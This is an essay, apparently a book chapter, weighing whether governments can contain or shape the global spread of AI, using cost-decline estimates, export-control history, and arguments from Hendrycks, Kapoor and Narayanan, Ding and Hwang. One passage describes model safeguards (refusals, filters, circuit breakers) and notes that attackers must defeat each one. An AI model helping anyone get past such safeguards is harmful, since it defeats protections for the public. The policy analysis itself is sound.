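Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls. They related a model's capability C to the compute F used in training:

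C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared a training recipe. They found an average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

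Suppose that a training run costs $100 million today and that hardware prices stay the same. The cost of reaching the same capability would fall by a factor of six each year, to about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $460,000 after three. A small company could then afford a project that only a large one can afford today.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations gave factors of 5 and 4, and the third gave 20, which Ho and colleagues could not explain. After three years, the run would cost about $1.6 million with a factor of 4 and $12,500 with a factor of 20. Their full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means the cost does not fall.

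The calculation also covers only the final training run, not salaries, data, experiments or failed attempts, which may not get cheaper at the same rate. Falling chip prices would reduce the cost of the run further, while a chip shortage would raise it. A newcomer benefits from better algorithms only if someone publishes them or the newcomer rediscovers them. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, but lacked the data to check this. They also excluded models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which may be cheaper. Their scale measures general capability, and the cost of a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

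Someone who downloads published weights pays only to run the model, and that cost is falling too. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, on hacking tasks that both solved reliably. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

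Cheaper replication does not necessarily end the leader's advantage, because the leader can use the better algorithms too. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant. A rival that starts level with the frontier, learns every new algorithm and never gets more compute would therefore gain 0.6 units in two years, while the frontier would gain 1.1. The rival would then be half a unit behind, or about 11 months at the frontier's pace. A government would have succeeded if it wanted to stay ahead of this rival, but failed if it wanted to keep the rival from a dangerous capability half a unit above the starting level.

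## The argument that containment must fail

The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls several-fold each year, so a ban on that level gets harder to enforce every year. People who hold the acceptance view conclude that governments should stop trying to contain AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. The knowledge needed to build advanced AI is public or will leak.
2. The cost of matching any given capability keeps falling.
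3. No physical bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips, lasts.
4. Restriction therefore buys only delay.
5. The delay is worth less than it costs in trade, science and liberty.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the technology, and together they support premise 4. If premise 4 is true, containment in the strict sense must fail. But a government has reason to give up restriction altogether only if premise 5 is also true.

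### Knowledge, cost and physical bottlenecks

Developers have already published much of what a newcomer needs. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that the core techniques for building AI systems are well known. Companies also struggle to guard what they haven't published, as even some advocates of stricter controls admit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging app, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They thought that keeping secrets from a superpower could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers were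 Chinese nationals.

But published techniques are not enough to build a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, found that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability, partly because money alone can't buy the know-how the leading laboratories have accumulated. A defender of premise 1 can answer that employees take know-how with them when they change jobs, and that anyone who downloads a finished model needs very little of it. So the premise is close to true for people content with a published model, but only partly true for a state that wants to train a better one.

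Few people dispute premise 2, but falling costs weaken efforts to keep a state below a fixed level of capability much more than efforts to keep it behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a determined state can always build last year's model, but by then its adversaries may have something better.

Cheap AI also does not always make harm easy to cause. Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone planning a biological attack needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill as well as information. They see this as a reason to let models spread, because a government can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without restricting AI.

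Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, and Kahn defend premise 3 in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has no input that its owners can keep from everyone else, as the owners of enriched uranium and plutonium can. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn expect this dominance to be temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong commercial motive to catch up. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and note that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

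Hendrycks and colleagues reply that compute is the best predictor of what a model can do, citing a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. This figure makes their case look stronger than it is, because newer models have usually had both more compute and better algorithms, and a correlation can't separate their effects.

A "temporary" bottleneck can still last a long time, and Horowitz and Kahn give no date by which Chinese factories will match TSMC. Premise 3 is probably true over several decades, but an official deciding what to do in the next five years needs to know how long this bottleneck will last.

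### The proposal to treat chips like uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues still want to restrict AI, using methods that states already use against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They would deter rival superpowers from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. They don't expect to keep advanced AI from China, and would deny dangerous capabilities only to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They call this denial nonproliferation, and it has three pillars: compute security, information security and AI security.

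Compute security means treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its location by timing signals between itself and several landmarks. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to check that the chip is in the right country. If it isn't, the chip could shut itself down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not to end it.

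Information security protects model weights and research ideas from well-resourced terrorists and from employees who might leak them out of conviction. Companies would give access to the weights only to staff who need it, and governments would help vet them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody can recall weights after publication.

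AI security means putting safeguards on the models that the public can use. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Virologists and others with a good reason could get fuller access after an identity check. Each safeguard has flaws, but an attacker has to get past every safeguard, and some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Government testers would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly responsible if its model helped to cause a catastrophe.

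The plan allows for a rival superpower catching up, so it avoids a common objection to controls. But compute security is poorly suited to stopping terrorists, who need only a good enough model and a few chips to run it, and AI security doesn't help much once someone publishes the weights. The plan therefore depends mostly on the agreement not to publish dangerous models, which would need China's consent now that a Chinese company makes the best open model. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would consent out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated on nuclear arms. Moonshot's decision in November 2026 to publish a model that matched Mythos 5 suggests that such an agreement is not close, at least for hacking.

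Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry, so nuclear-style controls would burden far more legitimate activity. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear inspectors can watch for a clear line between civilian and military work, because a country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. AI has no such line, because a model that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Other countries can also detect a shipment of reactors or centrifuges much more easily than a copied file. But Klyman and Piliero accept one part of the comparison. Because training needs a finite supply of chips, governments can influence who builds the most advanced models, even if they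 can't control where the finished models go.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI becomes more strategically valuable as it performs better, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb changes a state's position. They count this difference against the nuclear model, but it also weakens the case for accepting diffusion. By this reasoning, delaying a rival's nuclear program loses most of its value once the rival has a bomb. But if the value of AI depends on how good it is and how many copies a state can run, a rival that gets it late or has few chips is still worse off.

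### Four earlier attempts at control

Governments have restricted the materials for nuclear bombs since the 1940s. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, but eight decades on only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group does. The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium explains this better than secrecy about bomb design. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) recounts that an American magazine, The Progressive, proposed to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government's case against it ended without a ruling after another article on the subject appeared elsewhere. Even with the materials so scarce, Kapoor and Narayanan point out, the controls have required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

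Encryption software is the standard example of a technology that a government failed to control. After the Second World War the United States classed all cryptography as munitions, so a company needed a separate licence for each export. In the 1970s academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The government sought legal control over such research but got only a voluntary arrangement under which authors could submit papers to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

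The US government did much better at controlling products, according to Diffie and Landau. The typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad and did not want to pay for two versions of each product. Export rules therefore kept strong encryption out of products sold in the United States as well.

This arrangement broke down in the 1990s. A 1992 deal let companies easily export certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a code, and a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. In 1998 the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit keys, whose 16 extra bits made them about 65,000 times harder to break, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. The programmer Philip Zimmermann had already written PGP, an email program with keys far longer than the rules permitted. A grand jury investigated for over a year before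 dropping the case, and MIT Press published the program as a book in a typeface that scanners could read. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that in September 1999 the government announced exceptions for keys of any length, after a technical review, for most users outside terrorist countries. The government issued the new rules in January 2000.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat. Internet commerce needed encryption, and foreign programmers could add it to open-source software that left the United States without it. European governments stopped cooperating after evidence surfaced that the United States might be using its surveillance network for commercial spying. The American armed forces also wanted to buy commercial products with good security. The courts mattered less than people often suppose. An appeals court ruled for a student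 who claimed a free-speech right to publish encryption code, but then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

Diffie and Landau nevertheless conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For much of that time, the policy was easy to maintain because few civilians wanted encryption. Once commercial demand was strong, the controls lasted only about a decade. The controls also left ordinary communications poorly protected. The case is therefore better evidence that a long delay may not be worth the harm it causes than that a government can't achieve one.

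The United States and its allies ran a much broader system against the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which for 45 years from 1949 restricted sales of strategic goods such as computers and advanced machine tools. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, note that no treaty bound its 17 members and that only the United States controlled re-exports. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) lists ways around it, including legal trade, scientific exchanges, illegal sales and spying.

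The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes the scale of the leakage of Western technology to the Soviet Union. Between 1976 and 1980, the Soviet acquisition programme met more than 3,500 requests for Western hardware and documents. By Soviet estimates, about 70% of the items were under export control. In the most notorious case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling equipment that the Soviet navy used to make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder for American forces to track.

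Yet according to the panel, the Soviet Union was still at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technologies in 1990. The United States led in 15 of 20 areas with military uses, up from 13 four years earlier. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom, in effect, worked. But their own evidence also fits another explanation. They describe a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, and an economy run this way might have fallen behind without any controls. The case does show that a large gap can persist despite heavy leakage. Galeev and Sastry also warn that China is a harder target, because it can retaliate against its suppliers, sells its technology worldwide and recruits foreign engineers.

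Commercial satellites are an example of one country controlling something that others also sell. According to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), the United States treated them as munitions from 1976 until 2014, except between 1996 and 1998. (ITAR is the American set of rules on arms exports.) The munitions controls returned after two American companies allegedly helped a Chinese rocket maker work out why its launches had failed. Officials feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles.

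The US Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) judged these controls ineffective, because foreign companies sold equivalent satellites and parts with fewer conditions. Foreign buyers avoided American parts, so American companies lost sales and the US government lost track of what other countries were building. In May 2014 the government published rules moving most commercial satellites to a list with more flexible export rules, as reported in SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014). It kept the stricter rules for military satellites and the best imaging satellites, and American companies still could not sell satellites to China.

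It is less clear how much the controls hurt American companies. The Space Review estimated that satellite makers lost $2.5 billion to $6 billion after 1999, mainly because of the controls. Over roughly the same period, the French company Alcatel, which advertised a satellite free of American controls, doubled its market share to over 20%. The American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Hoffner points out that the fall coincided with a crash in the telecommunications industry, and that the share recovered to 69% in 2013, while the controls were still in force. The most profitable satellite sold as free of American controls turned out to contain controlled American parts. The losses were probably real, but the claim that the controls were driving American companies out of the market was wrong.

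These controls lasted where outsiders needed a scarce physical input from the countries imposing them, and broke down where outsiders could freely copy information. Bomb designs became less secret, but the materials stayed scarce. Encryption needed only published code and an ordinary computer. Satellites are physical, but other countries could build them, so scarcity helps a government only if the countries that control the supply act together. CoCom's members controlled most advanced machines at first, but lost some of that control as places such as Taiwan and South Korea began making their own computers.

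Published AI model weights are as easy to copy as encryption code, but the largest training clusters are more like the machine tools that CoCom restricted, which few countries could make and others gradually learned to copy. No AI input is as hard to replace as uranium, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A government can therefore expect to limit the training of frontier models for some years, but it has little hope of withdrawing a model that others have downloaded.

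### Whether the delay is worth its price

For AI, then, premise 4 is probably true, except for the word "only". Restriction can also limit how much of a capability a rival gets, because a state with few chips can run few copies of a model. More importantly, a government may still be able to usefully delay a capability that no one can contain for ever. Horowitz and Kahn themselves write that export controls give a country "a window of time", and that the policy question is what to do with it.

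Suppose a new hacking model would let criminals do £100 million of damage a month until defenders finish six months of repairs. If both sides get the model at once, the damage comes to £600 million. If a restriction gives defenders the model four months before criminals get it, and the defenders start repairs immediately, the criminals have only two months and do £200 million of damage. If the defenders wait until the criminals have the model too, the restriction only postpones the £600 million. A restriction that cost £300 million would therefore be worthwhile only if the defenders used the extra time. Premises 1 to 4 are true in both cases, so they can't establish premise 5.

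The best argument for premise 5 is that restrictions do more harm than their supporters expect. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about "extraordinary" interventions, by which they mean measures that act on predicted harms instead of demonstrated ones, restrict people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. They also expect such measures to escalate. To keep a capability from everyone who might misuse it, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. A new technology would then bring demands for new restrictions, whereas the nuclear controls did not need rebuilding every few years.

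The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 had several of these drawbacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and that the French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Washington exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. But allies may remember the episode for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington would deny access to GPS was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

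These examples don't show that every restriction does more harm than good. Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls on chips "a modest intervention" and think that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Their objection is strongest against attempts to keep a capability from everyone indefinitely, which are the least promising and require the most intrusive enforcement. Premise 5 may well hold for a ban on open models but not for giving defenders a few months' early access.

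Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments would use a delay well. They think the US federal government is bad at passing laws, finding money and coordinating many agencies, all of which are needed to prepare society for dangerous capabilities. It may prefer to restrict AI companies because the executive can do that alone. If it then neglects its defences, a breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could undo the restriction and leave everyone exposed. This is a good reason not to rely on restriction alone, but it does not favour acceptance, because a government that prepares badly with an extra four months is unlikely to prepare better without them.

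## The argument that the outcome can still be shaped

A government that can't contain AI may still be able to influence what happens as it spreads. Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, two researchers who were then working for the White House and the State Department, took this position in a book that Democracy Digest summarised. They rejected as too fatalistic the idea that AI will benefit autocracies at the expense of democracies. The case for the shaping view rests on four claims:

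1. It matters when a capability spreads, to whom and on what terms, and not only whether it spreads.
2. Governments can change the timing, reach and terms.
3. A country gains from adopting AI widely as well as from inventing it.
4. AI research can change direction, and funders can influence where it goes.

If the first two claims are true, a selective measure can be worthwhile even if AI is certain to spread. The other two claims widen a government's options to include measures that don't restrict access, such as training its workforce or funding a neglected field of research.

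### Timing, reach and terms

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* frames the first claim as a question of "how quickly, to whom, and on what terms" AI spreads, which applies whether frontier models are easy or hard to copy. A delay gives defenders time to make repairs, a shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model a state can run, and a supplier can cut off a customer who only rents access.

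The claim is weakest for a danger that nobody can build a defence against. In that case, delay only postpones the harm, though some extra years without it are still worth having.

History partly supports the claim that governments can shape how technology spreads. After four decades of leaky Western controls, the Soviet Union was still years behind in most key technologies. But controls can also backfire, as US satellite controls did when they drove foreign buyers to other suppliers. It is easier to show that policy affects the outcome than that officials can predict how.

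### Ding's marathon

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has spent years on the third claim. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. Ding expects countries to compete over decades to spread AI through their economies. American security officials tend to imagine a race that will end within a few years, won by the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

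The argument depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology can raise productivity in almost every industry, but only after firms have reorganised their work, trained their staff and waited for other inventions that make it useful. In an interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, yet by 1970 the United States had spread it more widely. Even in the United States, the gain in productivity came four decades after the first dynamo, because it required other inventions such as steam turbines. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding similarly says that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because machinery gradually spread through its whole economy, although cotton mills got the attention.

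In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's ability to invent from its "diffusion capacity", its ability to spread inventions through its economy. Ding cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. To compare China with the United States, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups and averaged each country's world rankings. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. Ding concluded that China had a "diffusion deficit" and that people who counted its patents and papers were overestimating it.

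If Ding is right, the most useful AI policies are fairly ordinary. The testimony recommends supporting community colleges and setting up centres that help small businesses adopt AI techniques. Ding limits the argument to economic growth and accepts that invention may deserve priority when the concern is military power.

Some of this evidence is out of date. Ding's figures on cloud computing are from 2018, and the testimony repeated a claim that Chinese language models were years behind their foreign competitors. By 2026 they were only months behind. That error was about invention, so it does not refute the theory that adoption matters more. But newer evidence on adoption is mixed. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. China still had 2.6 times as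 many users because its population is so much larger. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, because it has put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. A survey of chatbot users would miss much of that, and productivity probably depends more on AI in factories than on chatbots.

The marathon argument supports the shaping view but weakens the case for export controls. If adoption decides the outcome, a government can do a lot to improve its own country's position, but it achieves less by keeping a rival from the newest model for six months, which helps the acceptance view. Ding draws this conclusion about controls in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 ChinAI newsletter. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, chip controls have less benefit, and their drawbacks,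 such as a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers, have more time to appear.

In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also considers the damage that AI does along the way. Jackson expects accidents and misuse to become routine as companies connect AI agents to complicated systems, so the long-run winner will be whoever accumulates the largest net benefit. In Jackson's illustration, a country that loses the initial race later adopts the same technology with costs 5% lower than the leader's, and eventually overtakes the leader.

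The result depends heavily on how large the costs are. Suppose both countries get a yearly benefit B from AI. The winner bears yearly costs C and has a head start of D years, and the runner-up's costs are lower by a fraction r. The time the runner-up needs to catch up, counted from its own start, is

T = D × (B − C) / (r × C)

With a benefit of 100, harm of 90, a head start of one year and r at 5%, the runner-up catches up in about 2.2 years. If the harm is only 20, catching up takes 80 years. Better risk management can therefore overturn a lead quickly if AI does almost as much harm as good, but takes far longer if the harm is small.

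### Hwang's terrain strategy

A government could also try to change the technology that countries are competing over. Tim Hwang, a former Google policy lead, called this a "terrain strategy" in *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (2020), a paper written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The paper starts from the worry that authoritarian states have structural advantages in machine learning, or AI that learns from data. They can collect personal data with few legal obstacles and deploy systems without public consent. They also have a stronger motive to invest, because AI helps them watch and control their populations.

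Facial recognition was Hwang's main example. The Chinese company SenseTime worked with the government on surveillance, which gave it many faces to train on and a chance to test its products at scale. American companies faced critical journalists, city bans and proposed laws on consent. Hwang wanted democracies to fund research that would make advantages like SenseTime's matter less, rather than loosen their privacy rules to keep up. Since companies already paid for a great deal of AI research, Hwang argued that governments should act as a "gap filler" and support work that the market neglected.

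The first area was learning from less data. Google and Facebook had little reason to work on this because they owned enormous datasets. Few-shot learning aims to teach a system a new task from a handful of examples. In simulation, a virtual robot arm practises picking up virtual objects, and a real arm then uses what it learned. In self-play, a system improves by competing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo first studied 30 million moves from human games of Go, but its successor AlphaZero needed none.

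Hwang expected only "narrow parity" from these methods. A simulation works when its designers understand the rules, as they do for grasping a cup, but nobody can simulate a crowd's behaviour as well. The methods also replace data with computation, so democracies would need plenty of affordable compute.

The second area was making AI acceptable to people who are free to refuse it. Hwang proposed work on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its output), preventing discrimination, and privacy. For example, homomorphic encryption lets a developer train a model on data that stays encrypted, and federated learning lets a developer train one on data that stays on separate devices. If citizens trusted such systems, democracies could adopt AI sooner without forcing it on anyone. Foreign customers might also come to expect these features, and companies from authoritarian states would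 then have to spend money to provide them.

In the third and most aggressive area, Hwang wanted governments to turn research on weaknesses in AI systems into tools for people living under surveillance, such as free clothing patterns that defeat face recognition. If such tools made surveillance unreliable, regimes would have less reason to invest in AI. The tools would draw on findings such as that small changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make a computer vision system misread it. Hwang conceded that the same technique could fool a system that looks for cancer cells, and that companies, universities and government agencies were already prioritizing research on these weaknesses.

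### How the assumptions have held up

The assumption that authoritarian states have an advantage in data has held up worst. Face images help train facial recognition, but the models that came to dominate AI learn mostly from text. Ding's testimony lists a shortage of good Chinese-language data and political limits on speech among the reasons Chinese language models were behind in 2023. Censorship had turned the supposed advantage into a handicap, though not a decisive one, given how close Chinese developers have since come to the frontier.

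Few-shot learning did arrive, through a method that Hwang's paper does not describe. Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request, but only because developers first train them on vast amounts of text. Private companies paid for this training, which made data and compute more important, not less. Hwang's warning about compute has therefore held up better than the plan it qualified. Of the Chinese language models that Ding and a colleague examined, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese chips.

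The other two advantages also look smaller than they did. Microsoft's estimate provides no evidence that authoritarian governments get more of their people to use AI, although state direction may have helped AI spread through Chinese industry. On motives, Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. A working paper described by the HBS AI Institute similarly finds that China treats AI as an input into production. A government with those aims would keep investing even if its surveillance systems worked much less well. Hwang partly anticipated this, predicting that economic opportunities would keep authoritarian regimes from giving up AI altogether.

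AI research has changed direction since 2020, so Hwang was right that the field is malleable. But the largest change came from companies pursuing profit, not from any government's plan. The fourth claim is easiest to defend in Hwang's version, in which public money goes to useful work that companies neglect. Steering the whole field would be much harder for a government because, by Jackson's account, American investment in advanced AI already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

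### Competitive strategies from the Cold War to AI

Hwang's third area applies the older idea of making a rival's preferred course more expensive. Andrew Marshall, a strategist at RAND, developed it in a 1972 report on competition with the Soviet Union. According to *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a review written for the Pentagon, Marshall saw the contest as essentially endless, with limited resources on both sides. In his view, the United States should therefore ask, before buying a weapon, what strategy would give it an advantage in that part of the contest. It should also try to spend less to reach its goals than the Soviet Union spent to reach its own.

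To do this, planners had to know the rival's habits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) recounts that Marshall and a RAND colleague, Joseph Loftus, studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending and found that the German invasion had left the Soviet Union inclined to invest heavily in air defences. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* shows how Americans could exploit such a habit. Stealth aircraft are hard to see on radar, so the Soviet Union might have to spend tens of billions of roubles on new defences.

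The Pentagon adopted competitive strategies as a formal programme in 1986. Andre reports that it had practically stopped working by January 1989, so its short duration is little evidence of whether the idea succeeds.

A paper for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, applied Marshall's reasoning to AI in the early 2020s. It counted 52 countries with American security guarantees, compared with five allies for Russia and one for China, and concluded that the United States should compete through its alliances. It recommended that democracies sharpen five "edges":

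- **Hardware:** exploit their control of advanced chips and the machines that make them.
- **Data:** share datasets that are not sensitive, and support research into methods that need less personal data.
- **Talent:** train and exchange AI researchers among allies.
- **Innovation:** work together on selected problems, using the roughly two-thirds of world research and development that democracies carry out.
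- **Rule-setting:** shape international norms and standards, and build a common market for AI.

The hardware edge is closest to what Marshall had in mind, because it sets an allied strength against something China lacks. The others would mostly strengthen democracies, and would be sensible even without a rival. The paper also acknowledges that the American and Chinese economies depend on each other, which is a large difference from the Cold War. The Soviet Union could not answer a stealth bomber by cutting off an American company's sales, whereas a measure that hurts a Chinese AI company may also hurt its American suppliers.

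### Small effects and countermoves

Critics can accept all four claims and still doubt that trying to shape the outcome is worthwhile. An article in Lawfare grants that American superiority in AI can help "on the margin", but objects that people who talk of a race treat pursuing this marginal benefit as an absolute duty. They then stop weighing costs against benefits, which they would do for any other technology. Supporters of shaping can agree, since they claim only that some measures do more good than harm. But the criticism does mean that they can't defend a costly policy merely by showing that it has some effect.

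Rivals also respond. A chip control may slow a Chinese developer this year but, as Ding warns, speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that foreigners can't restrict. A regime that learns how protesters fool its cameras may buy better ones. Under Marshall's approach, a government expects such responses and tries to make them expensive. A rival that spends money copying old chips has less to spend on other things. But this works only until the rival has built its own supply, at which point the other side permanently loses its leverage.

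The approach also depends on predicting how the rival will respond. *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, a study of missiles and fighters by Ekman, an American air force colonel, concludes that such strategies can succeed if planners forecast Chinese reactions correctly and count their own costs accurately. Planners have often forecast rivals' reactions badly. *Surviving and Shaping Long Term Competitions* criticises early American forecasts for treating the Soviet government as a single rational actor. RAND analysts, for example, assumed that it would move its bomber bases deep into the interior, where American aircraft would have more trouble hitting them. The strategist Thomas Mahnken was more hopeful, saying in Small Wars Journal that American understanding of the Soviet Union was imperfect but good enough to exploit its tendencies. That understanding took decades of study,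 and AI policy has had only a few years. Measures that help whatever the rival does, such as training workers, are therefore less risky than ones that need a particular reaction.

### Exports and the risk of a permanent lead

Some of the measures conflict with each other. A scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai describes how American policy has shifted from restricting China's access to technology towards competing for the world market. The US government's 2025 AI plan aims to export a complete set of American chips, models, software and standards to allies and partners. Every such sale also spreads AI capability, because chips in a foreign data centre can serve users whom the US government would rather exclude, and local engineers gain experience they can take elsewhere.

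Whether an export speeds up spread depends on what the customer would have done without it. If a ministry would otherwise download a Chinese model, an American sale changes the supplier and the terms, but if it has no alternative, the sale gives it the capability sooner. Exporters also should not expect much loyalty. Ding doubts that any country's AI will be all American or all Chinese, and points out that the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ding's marathon is mainly about adoption at home, so it largely avoids the problem of exports speeding up spread.

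A more basic objection is that a lead in AI may reinforce itself. If AI systems can do AI research, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, and its lead grows until nobody can catch up, so the competition would not be a marathon. According to Ding's newsletter, Anthropic made a similar argument in a May 2026 paper. It said the United States has only a limited time to set the conditions of the competition, and called for stronger efforts to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories.

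Ding replies that people have been predicting AGI within two years since at least 2017, and that even self-improving AI would spread slowly because organisations have to adapt. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, their team at one point spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. A whole army or economy would need far longer to adjust. A reader of the newsletter objected that Ding was not taking seriously the chance of massive improvement on a short timeline.

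The reader has a point, because a laboratory can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not prevent a runaway lead in capability. It would only delay when that lead produced wealth or military power, and very capable AI might shorten the delay. But no developer has yet built a lasting lead. Moonshot matched Mythos 5 in about five months, even though leading developers were already using AI heavily in their own work. Jackson also doubts that the winner of a sprint could keep the benefits to itself for long, because everyone else would have a strong incentive to obtain the technology.

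If a permanent lead is possible, that weakens Ding's marathon view more than the broader argument that the outcome can be shaped. The outcome would stay open until someone gained that lead. In the meantime, the choices of a government with frontier developers would matter more than ever, though a country without any would have little influence over who won. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster whichever course AI takes and that leave its leaders as many options as possible. A government can start on such measures before it knows whether the competition is a sprint or a marathon.

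## Restricting chips and computing power

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI, whether to keep its own lead or to stop the rival from gaining a permanent one, needs an input it can withhold. Chips are the best candidate because they are physical goods, few companies can make them, and a frontier developer needs many of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares them with the equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. Each item on the group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

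Frontier training is also hard to hide, because it needs large, costly data centres. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, released four years earlier. Belfield concludes that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. This would change if better algorithms sharply reduced the compute needed, or if developers learned to spread one training run over many small sites.

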